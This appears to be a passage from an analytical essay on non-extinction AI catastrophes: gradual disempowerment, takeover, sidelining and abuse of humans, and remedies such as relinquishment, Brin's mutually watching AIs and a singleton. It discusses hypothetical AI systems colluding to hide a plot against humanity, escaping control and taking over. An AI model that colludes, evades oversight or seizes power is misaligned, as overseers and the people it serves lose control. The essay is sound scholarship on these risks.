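Bostrom thought that today's prosperity makes such outcomes look less likely than they are. Average incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, which grows slowly because humans take many years to grow up and often don't want many children. An upload could copy itself almost at once. If an upload economy doubled every year while its population doubled every month, then after a year 4,096 times as many uploads would share twice as much wealth. Average income would have fallen to about one two-thousandth of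 what it was.

Art and play can impress others, as a peacock's tail impresses peahens, but Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that they would survive for that reason. First, uploads that copy themselves don't need to attract mates. Second, they could prove their abilities by letting an auditor inspect their minds, just as a bank looks at a borrower's accounts rather than his watch. Third, some kinds of display have little value in themselves, such as the ceremonies at which rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

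A group can lose this kind of competition without dying out. Suppose agents who enjoy life own 99% of all wealth and increase it by 2% a year, while agents who only work own 1% and increase it by 3% a year. The workers will own half of everything after about 470 years and 99% after about 940. Yet at the halfway point the agents who enjoy life will be more than 10,000 times as rich as when they started. They will have lost control of the future even though their wealth grew every year. Bostrom still called such an outcome a disaster, because the workers would consume resources that others could have used better.

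A patient agent could avoid falling behind by saving. Someone who loves music can save as hard as any rival for a thousand years and build concert halls afterwards. Bostrom gave several reasons why this might fail. The more productive agents might steal from the others or get governments to write laws in their favour. The music lover's values might change over that time. And if a million people all want music to survive, each may leave the others to pay. He concluded that only a single world authority could reliably control such competition. He argued that nobody has good grounds for assuming that progress will continue to favour what people value, but he didn't claim that either scenario would happen.

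### Owners, voters and loyal machines

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual decline describes only feedback that makes things worse, and leaves out most of what societies do when they are in trouble. People who lose their jobs also organise, protest and elect new governments. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. He also thinks that the expectation of superintelligence alone could cause upheaval long before any machine warranted it, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a healthy bank.

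This makes a smooth slide into irrelevance less likely, but who would win the conflict is unclear. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and countries that resist AI to fall behind those that don't. Past victories are also hard to interpret, because workers won shorter hours and wider voting rights partly through strikes and partly because governments needed them to fight wars. Laws against cruelty to animals show that those with no bargaining power can still gain some protection, but it comes from people who have power and care about them. People who want to resist would therefore do better to start while employers and governments still need them.

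Owners may be in a stronger position than workers. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of company, with human owners, through which AI systems would act. To the worry that such companies would speed up gradual disempowerment, it replies that the money from automation has to go somewhere, and that a human owner wouldn't want an AI to spend the company's assets on whims. Ownership gives this protection as long as the owner can tell what the AI is doing. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and power and lost much of their power to entrepreneurs. Many of them stayed rich for generations, so the example better supports the fear of losing influence than the fear of losing everything. Ownership would also protect some people far more than others, since the poorer half of the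 world's adults own only about 2% of its wealth.

Everyone else would have to rely on votes. Pensioners in rich democracies offer some hope. Governments treat them with care because they vote in large numbers, even though most no longer work, few could serve in an army, and they receive a lot of public money. But the workers who pay for pensions have parents and expect to grow old themselves. AI systems and their owners would have no such reason to be generous to people who had stopped working. Votes also matter only if officials, police and soldiers, or the machines that replace them, respect the result.

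AI might help people keep control. If every citizen had a loyal AI adviser as capable as those of the government and large companies, it could read a 2,000-page bill overnight, explain who would lose from it and help organise the opposition. Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates like these among their suggestions, but they deny that making each AI do what its user wants is enough. A factory owner's loyal AI might see that all factory owners will be worse off if nobody can afford their goods. It would still advise him to automate, because refusing alone would bankrupt him and change nothing. Loyal AIs would make it easier to notice the danger, and perhaps to negotiate and monitor an agreement that bound every factory. But people would still have to want the agreement, and the most powerful might prefer things as they were.

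In the past, automation has always been followed by new kinds of work. When calculators took over arithmetic, people moved to jobs that required them to understand what the numbers meant. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, reply that AI could learn the new jobs too. Jobs in which customers want a human being might last, such as priest, athlete or nanny. People could go on paying one another for these services indefinitely, but they would still need food and electricity. To get these, somebody in the human economy would have to own farmland or power stations, or have something that the owners wanted.

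### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating tasks to a machine doesn't permanently disempower people if they can still overrule it, replace it or change the institutions that rely on it. We can learn much more from the recent evidence about how fast people are delegating than about whether they could stop.

The largest study of how people defer to AI, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used AI models to classify 1.5 million private conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. It looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users might let Claude make moral judgements for them or take decisions that ought to reflect their own values. The most common severe risk was that of false beliefs, found in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risks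 of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Some users had Claude write every message they sent to a romantic partner, including the emojis, and decide how many hours they should wait before replying. A few later regretted it and said "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, the rate of moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The models may have changed, or different people may have begun to send feedback. They also found that users rated the risky conversations more favorably than average. This finding bears most directly on gradual disempowerment, because a company that trains its AI to please customers could end up encouraging them to depend on it. Still, asking a chatbot what to text a lover doesn't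 stop anyone from voting or owning a house, and people who never use chatbots could lose jobs and some political influence to machines.

Businesses delegate more to AI than individuals do. Anthropic reported in its Economic Index of September 2025 that 77% of business uses of Claude through its programming interface were automation, meaning the user handed over a task rather than working on it with the AI. The figure on its consumer website was about 50%. These companies were early adopters that chose tasks that suited the AI, and they could cancel the service if they disliked the results.

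AI companies have gone furthest in automating their own work. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based these figures on ratings made by its own models. But it had written in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but, as far as it could tell, not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

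The two statements fit together. If machines did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% of the time, making it only 1.35 times as fast. The work left to people limits the speed, and The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This keeps people involved, but it also gives the company a reason to remove them. In one future that Anthropic has sketched, humans stay in charge, but a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, so control would rest with at most one person for every hundred who used to do the work.

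Faster AI research would matter most if it fed on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when this would happen. Let algorithmic efficiency mean how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Suppose that a 1% rise in efficiency directly raises the rate of further improvements by *a*%, and raises the ability of AI systems by *c*%. Suppose also that a 1% rise in ability raises the rate of further improvements by *b*%. With no extra researchers or computing power, progress speeds up by itself only if

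*a* + *bc* > 1.

For example, if *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5, the total is 0.8. AI keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year, because new ideas become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them. If *b* doubles to 1.6, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left out the first possibility, in which machines can design better machines but each improvement is enough harder than the last to prevent an explosion.

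Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate from existing data. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the actual gain per point at about 9% since coding agents arrived, and thought it had been rising. Two of them called the calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

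Several prominent researchers also think AI finds only the easy improvements in research, as Cunningham and Shetty (2026) note in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 in computing to speed up the training of a small language model that people had already improved many times, and The Decoder reports that their contributions were small.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't need AI progress to accelerate, so none of these results about research can settle whether humans will lose influence. If AI improved more slowly every year but never stopped improving, machines could still end up doing nearly every job. A weak feedback loop would mainly give people more time to change their laws and institutions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges the opposite danger, that AI systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk that humans lose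 control.

Employment figures come closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of employed software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024. A third of the organisations in one survey expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year, while almost half expected little or no change. Overall employment data didn't yet show large-scale job losses. AI probably explains part of the fall among young developers, but technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose.

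A 20% fall in one occupation and age group doesn't amount to a loss of political influence. A lasting fall in workers' share of national income would be a more worrying sign, and Kulveit and colleagues would also like to measure AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make. The loss of junior jobs may also matter because, as *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns, companies that stop hiring beginners will eventually run out of experts. A firm that automates its programming this year can go back to human programmers next year if it is unhappy with the results, but in twenty years the experienced ones will have retired and there may be nobody who has learned to do the job.

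## Does separating these outcomes from extinction change what should be done?

A superintelligence that nobody could control might kill people, abuse them or leave them without a say. Someone who wants to keep a superintelligence under control may see no need to decide which of these results would be worst, since the same precautions could help prevent all three.

### One cause, one remedy

Let *L* be the probability that humanity loses control of superintelligent machines. Let *e*, *s* and *a* be the chances that a loss of control then ends in extinction, sidelining or abuse, and let *E*, *S* and *A* measure how much worse each of these is than a future that humans control. The expected harm is

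*L*(*eE* + *sS* + *aA*).

A policy that halves *L* halves the expected harm, as long as the numbers in the brackets add up to more than zero. People who disagree about whether abuse is worse than extinction can therefore support the same policy, unless they expect the successors' world to be better than the human one.

In *An audacious singularity analogy*, Wood (2025) uses "negative technological singularity" for all the horrific outcomes of runaway AI and proposes one way to avoid them. Wood, a futurist, wants developers to prioritise AI that people can inspect and that has no will of its own, such as the "Scientist AI" favoured by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the "Tool AI" favoured by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. He compares the problem to climate change, where pleading with people to use less energy achieves little, but they will happily switch to clean energy once it is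 cheaper. AI developers might likewise switch if safer systems could deliver the cures and wealth that people hope for.

A solar panel can replace a coal plant because both produce electricity, but an AI that only answers questions is a poorer replacement for one that can run a warehouse by itself. Businesses already use AI mostly to hand over whole tasks. Wood accepts that the line between safe and dangerous AI is hard to draw, and that transparency and lack of autonomy are not "silver bullets".

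The argument for a single remedy also depends on the bad outcomes all coming from loss of control. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, treats loss of control as one case of a wider danger. The better people understand nature, the more they can build and destroy, and superintelligence could speed up the discovery of weapons as well as cures. Nielsen worries most about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity. A perfectly obedient AI could give one to its owner. He also doubts that safeguards built into AI models will last. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent a few hundred dollars on further training to make an openly available language model much more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus.

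Nielsen points out that societies prevent fires with better materials, alarms and building codes, rather than by making matches safe. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on such measures by 2014. Similar defences against engineered diseases could prevent an extinction that controlling AI would not prevent. Better control of each machine would also do little about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence while every machine does what its owner wants.

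Even when loss of control is the cause, some policies change *e*, *s* and *a* rather than *L*. A policy that made extinction less likely but abuse more likely would look good to some people and terrible to others.

### Giving up dangerous research

In his 2000 essay, Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thought humanity had a better than even chance of surviving. Joy found neither estimate encouraging, and added that they left out "many horrid outcomes that lie short of extinction". He had been shaken by a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose crimes he condemned. The passage describes people becoming so dependent on machines that turning them off would be suicide, or an elite keeping everyone else as contented as domestic animals.

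His remedy was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. These weapons took enormous effort to invent, but once they existed, hostile states and terrorists could easily copy them. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for nearly two decades, which makes the precedent less reassuring.

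Joy thought that checking compliance would be difficult but possible. Nuclear weapons were relatively easy to check because inspectors could measure radioactivity and tell most military work from civilian work. Robotics and genetic engineering have no such clear division. Inspectors would need access to ordinary companies on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets, and scientists would need the courage to report violations. The biggest AI data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but the same computers can train a dangerous system or a harmless one, and more efficient algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability.

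Some critics rejected the whole idea of relinquishing research. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply from a founder of the transhumanist Extropy Institute, placed Joy in a long line of "theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats" who have attacked the pursuit of knowledge. MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) objected that it was arrogant to think human logic could anticipate the effects of research. In an example from Nielsen's essay, the designers of the American hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954 expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly believed that one form of lithium in the bomb would do nothing. Their mistake suggests that experts may not know which research to stop, but it is also a reason to be more careful.

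Brin doubts that a pause in AI research would work. *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an excerpt from his 2026 book in Metro Silicon Valley, describes the one scientific pause he considers a success. In 1975 biologists stopped some genetic engineering for about six months while they agreed on safety rules. The important laboratories were few, well known and willing to cooperate, and their governments supported them. Brin sees none of these conditions in AI, where some parties expect to make trillions of dollars. He thinks a forced pause would drive talented people into secret laboratories.

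If he is right, a ban could reduce one danger while increasing another. Suppose a ban cuts the chance that anyone builds superintelligence from 50% to 10%, but only secret and ruthless programmes are left to build it. Suppose too that any superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and that its chance of abusing people is 2% without the ban and 20% with it. The overall risk of extinction falls from 5% to 1%, while the overall risk of abuse rises from 1% to 2%. These figures are invented, but someone who thinks abuse would be much worse than extinction has a reason to consider who would break a ban as well as how many would obey it.

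A ban that everybody obeyed would prevent AI from wiping out, abusing or sidelining humanity. It would also make Brin's fourth future, a retreat from technology, more likely. People who place most of humanity's value in its long future would count a permanent retreat as an existential catastrophe too.

### Machines that watch one another

Brin's alternative to stopping research is to make powerful parties watch their rivals. *Third Millennium Problem-Solving* (Brin, 2008) includes slides dated 2006, when his essay on the four futures was circulating. One, headed "A.I. Goes Wrong", describes a scenario in which a company or nation builds dangerous machines to gain an advantage. His long-term defence was a better informed public, whose criticism would improve risky plans without stopping them all. He didn't want to leave protection to a professional elite, because he thought every earlier civilisation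 had tried this and failed.

In the 2006 slides, people did the watching. *The Real Reason to Ensure AI Rights*, an essay from the technology-ethics institute IEET, gives a reason to include the machines. No mind, however careful, can find all its own mistakes, so it needs others to point them out, and this is presumably true of artificial minds too. Brin told Gizmodo that open AI projects might find and correct their faults in time if rivals could criticise them, and that secrecy was the real danger.

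In *Preparing for our Posthuman Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Brin (2016) noted that preachers had told tyrants to behave for thousands of years with little success, and he didn't expect moral rules built into AI to work any better. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots must obey three laws that protect humans, but they eventually become clever enough to interpret the laws as they like. Brin hoped instead that friendly machines would do better than hostile ones because they would have humans as allies.

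He described how this might work in Wired's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, written after ChatGPT appeared. He thought people usually imagine AI as the property of a few giant institutions, a swarm that copies itself everywhere, or one all-powerful machine. These reminded him of feudalism, chaos and despotism. He proposed separate AI individuals of roughly equal strength, each with a registered name and a "soul kernel", identifying software that stays in one computer. Before doing business with an AI, a customer or another AI would contact the kernel to check its identity. An AI that reported another's wrongdoing might earn extra memory or processing power, and one that refused to identify itself would find few people willing to trade with it.

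This arrangement might keep working even after humans could no longer follow what the machines were doing. Suppose a plot against humanity needs 50 AIs to keep quiet, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that none of them does is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if all 50 are copies of one system and reason in the same way, they may all make the same choice, and the chance of silence is then 90%. A registered name identifies which AI did something, but doesn't give that AI different values from the others.

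The AIs might also gain more by cooperating than by informing on one another. Brin's book quotes Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who expects people's AI agents to combine to solve new problems. If the AIs ended up controlling the rewards, they would have no obvious reason to keep rewarding information that protected humans.

Even if rivalry among the machines worked as Brin hopes, it might not give people much power. Magna Carta protected the English barons who forced King John to accept it in 1215, but it did little for the country's many unfree tenants. AIs could similarly hold one another accountable while leaving humans with no say. Brin wants humans to keep influencing what counts as bad behaviour, but their judgement would matter less as the machines' affairs became harder for people to understand.

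Brin's proposal would make takeover by a single AI less likely, along with the abuse or extinction that might follow, but it could make other disasters more likely. Two equally strong AIs might ruin the Earth's environment because neither could risk being the first to stop growing, and a cruel AI can use threats of suffering only if there is another power to threaten. Competition also drives gradual disempowerment. Brin wrote of his remedy in Wired, "I don't know that it will work", though he thought nothing else could. He was still recommending it in January 2026, when he called it "really the only method that ever tamed human predators".

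### One authority above the competitors

Bostrom's 2004 essay on evolution recommended nearly the opposite, a single world authority to control competition. If minds that do nothing but work increase their wealth by 3% a year and minds that enjoy life by 2%, a yearly tax of just under 1% on the workers' wealth removes their lead. But if one country refuses to collect the tax, the workers can move there and their wealth will keep growing faster than everyone else's. Only a worldwide authority can prevent this.

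*What is a singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) uses "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and a good one might solve coordination problems that many independent powers could not. It need not be a world government in the usual sense. Bostrom's examples include a friendly superintelligence that nobody could threaten, an upload that had conquered the world, and a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another.

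A singleton would end arms races between AI powers, and it would have no rival to threaten by making hostages suffer. It could also slow industrial growth enough to keep the planet habitable. Extinction through war or competition would become less likely. Gradual disempowerment would also become less likely if the singleton used its power to protect people's share of the economy.

Nobody could defeat a cruel singleton or flee from it. Suppose any ruling power has a 10% chance of being cruel to everyone it governs. Under a singleton, there is then a 10% chance that everyone suffers. If ten independent powers each rule a tenth of the population, the chance that at least one is cruel rises to 65%, but the chance that all are cruel is only one in 10 billion. On average, a tenth of humanity suffers in both cases, so dividing power doesn't by itself reduce the expected number of victims, but it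 does leave other powers that might rescue them or take them in.

People who think losing the long future is the greatest danger therefore have a strong reason to prefer ten powers, since a good future would probably survive somewhere as long as the ten don't destroy one another. People who care most about preventing agony have to weigh the hope of rescue against the risk that rival powers will threaten one another with torture.

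The form of the authority also matters. A superintelligence serving as the singleton would remove many threats to human life, which might make extinction less likely. But humans would no longer decide their own future unless they could overrule it, so sidelining might become almost certain.

### Failures that do not end in mass suffering

Engineers often choose how a machine will fail. Air pressure holds a lorry's brakes off, so a serious leak stops the lorry instead of leaving it without brakes. Some people who work on s-risks want AI designers to do something similar, so that if a superintelligence escapes control, it is at least unlikely to cause enormous suffering.

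One danger is that a system could come to pursue the reverse of its goal. This has already happened on a small scale at OpenAI, where researchers reported in 2019 that a bug had reversed the sign of the rewards used to train a language model. Human raters had given very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers noticed only after training had finished, but the error did no lasting harm. Designers of a superintelligence might not get a second chance, so they would want it to check for such errors itself and shut down if it found one. They could also follow Yudkowsky's suggestion of never giving it a complete description of what people value.

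A second proposal, the "surrogate goal", is meant to make threats harmless. The designers give an AI an extra goal unrelated to anyone's welfare, such as preventing the creation of platinum spheres of one exact size. If the AI dislikes the spheres slightly more than it dislikes torture, an enemy who wants to put pressure on it should threaten to make spheres instead of threatening torture. If the enemy carries out the threat, spheres are made and no one is hurt. The AI must not become more willing to give in, or it will attract more threats. The enemy must also believe that the dislike is real, and the AI must pass it on to any system it builds.

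Surrogate goals would make abuse less likely without obviously making extinction more likely. Leaving human values out of an AI is a harder choice, because it would avoid near misses in which the AI keeps people alive in a condition they would hate, but would also leave the AI with no goal of sparing them. A designer who fears only extinction will want to include even a flawed concern for human life, while one who fears abuse more may prefer to leave it out until it is nearly perfect.

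An AI that simply respected other beings' boundaries might avoid both dangers. But if it took over, the most likely result might be that it sidelined humans, and designers who consider permanent powerlessness almost as bad as death wouldn't see that as much of an improvement.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy adds a little concern for human life to AI systems that might take over. It cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%. Of those 5 percentage points, 4 go to futures in which humans are sidelined and 1 to futures in which they are abused. Suppose also that a flourishing future has a value of 100, a future in which humans are sidelined 5, extinction 0, and a future in which humans are abused −200.

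The 4% chance of sidelining, valued at 5, adds 0.2 to the expected value of the future. The 1% chance of abuse, valued at -200, subtracts 2. The policy therefore lowers the expected value by 1.8, even though it halves the risk of extinction.

| Value of being sidelined | Value of abuse | Gain from sidelining | Loss from abuse | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −200 | +0.2 | −2 | −1.8 |
| 5 | −20 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
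| 60 | −200 | +2.4 | −2 | +0.4 |

If abuse is worth only −20, the policy breaks even. If a sidelined life is worth 60, perhaps because comfort, friends and family matter more than having a say, the policy helps even though abuse is still worth −200.

These values are invented, so the example can show which judgements matter but not whether any real policy is good. The policy helps if four times the value of being sidelined is greater than the harm of abuse. The value of flourishing makes no difference, because the policy doesn't change the chance of a flourishing future.

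How the 5 points divide matters just as much. With the original values, the policy breaks even if about one in 41 of the futures saved from extinction is abusive, and in the example the share is one in five. Published guesses about what a takeover would do to people differ by far more than it takes to change the result of this kind of calculation.

The calculation is much easier for a policy that prevents the loss of control altogether. If all 5 points went to flourishing, the expected value would rise by 5, regardless of how we value abuse or sidelining. The argument for a single remedy is right about this kind of policy.

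### What the public statements name

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Brin quotes the full sentence in the excerpt printed by Metro Silicon Valley, though he credits it only to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Nearly everyone agrees that killing all of humanity would be terrible, so the signers didn't have to settle what else makes a future bad. They also didn't have to agree on a policy, which made it easier for people who were building the technology to sign.

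The statement named only extinction, which left out a future in which everyone lived comfortably under machine rule. A company could claim to have met the statement's aim by building a superintelligence that kept everyone alive but ignored what they wanted. The statement also gave no reason for concern to someone who thought AI would never kill everyone but might help a dictator stay in power forever.

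The Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, covers more than extinction. Its introduction also mentions economic obsolescence, disempowerment, national security risks, and the loss of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people have signed it. The early signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

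The longer list gives people with very different fears a reason to sign the same document. A trade unionist may worry about jobs, a libertarian about freedom and a computer scientist about extinction. The demand for public support also protects people's say in whether to create successors at all, which a statement about extinction needn't mention. Even if scientists agreed that a superintelligence was safe, the ban would remain until the public wanted it lifted.

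We can infer less about what someone fears most from their signature on the 2025 statement. Its introduction lists extinction last, after the word "even", as though nothing could be worse, and omits endless torture, which some signers might fear more than death. Neither statement mentions the suffering of artificial minds, which might outnumber humans.

The 2025 statement also lost the support of the heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the 2023 one. Its wording about freedom and disempowerment may have had little to do with this. Signing the 2023 statement meant agreeing that a risk should be a priority, but signing the 2025 one would have meant agreeing to stop building what several of them had said they wanted to build.
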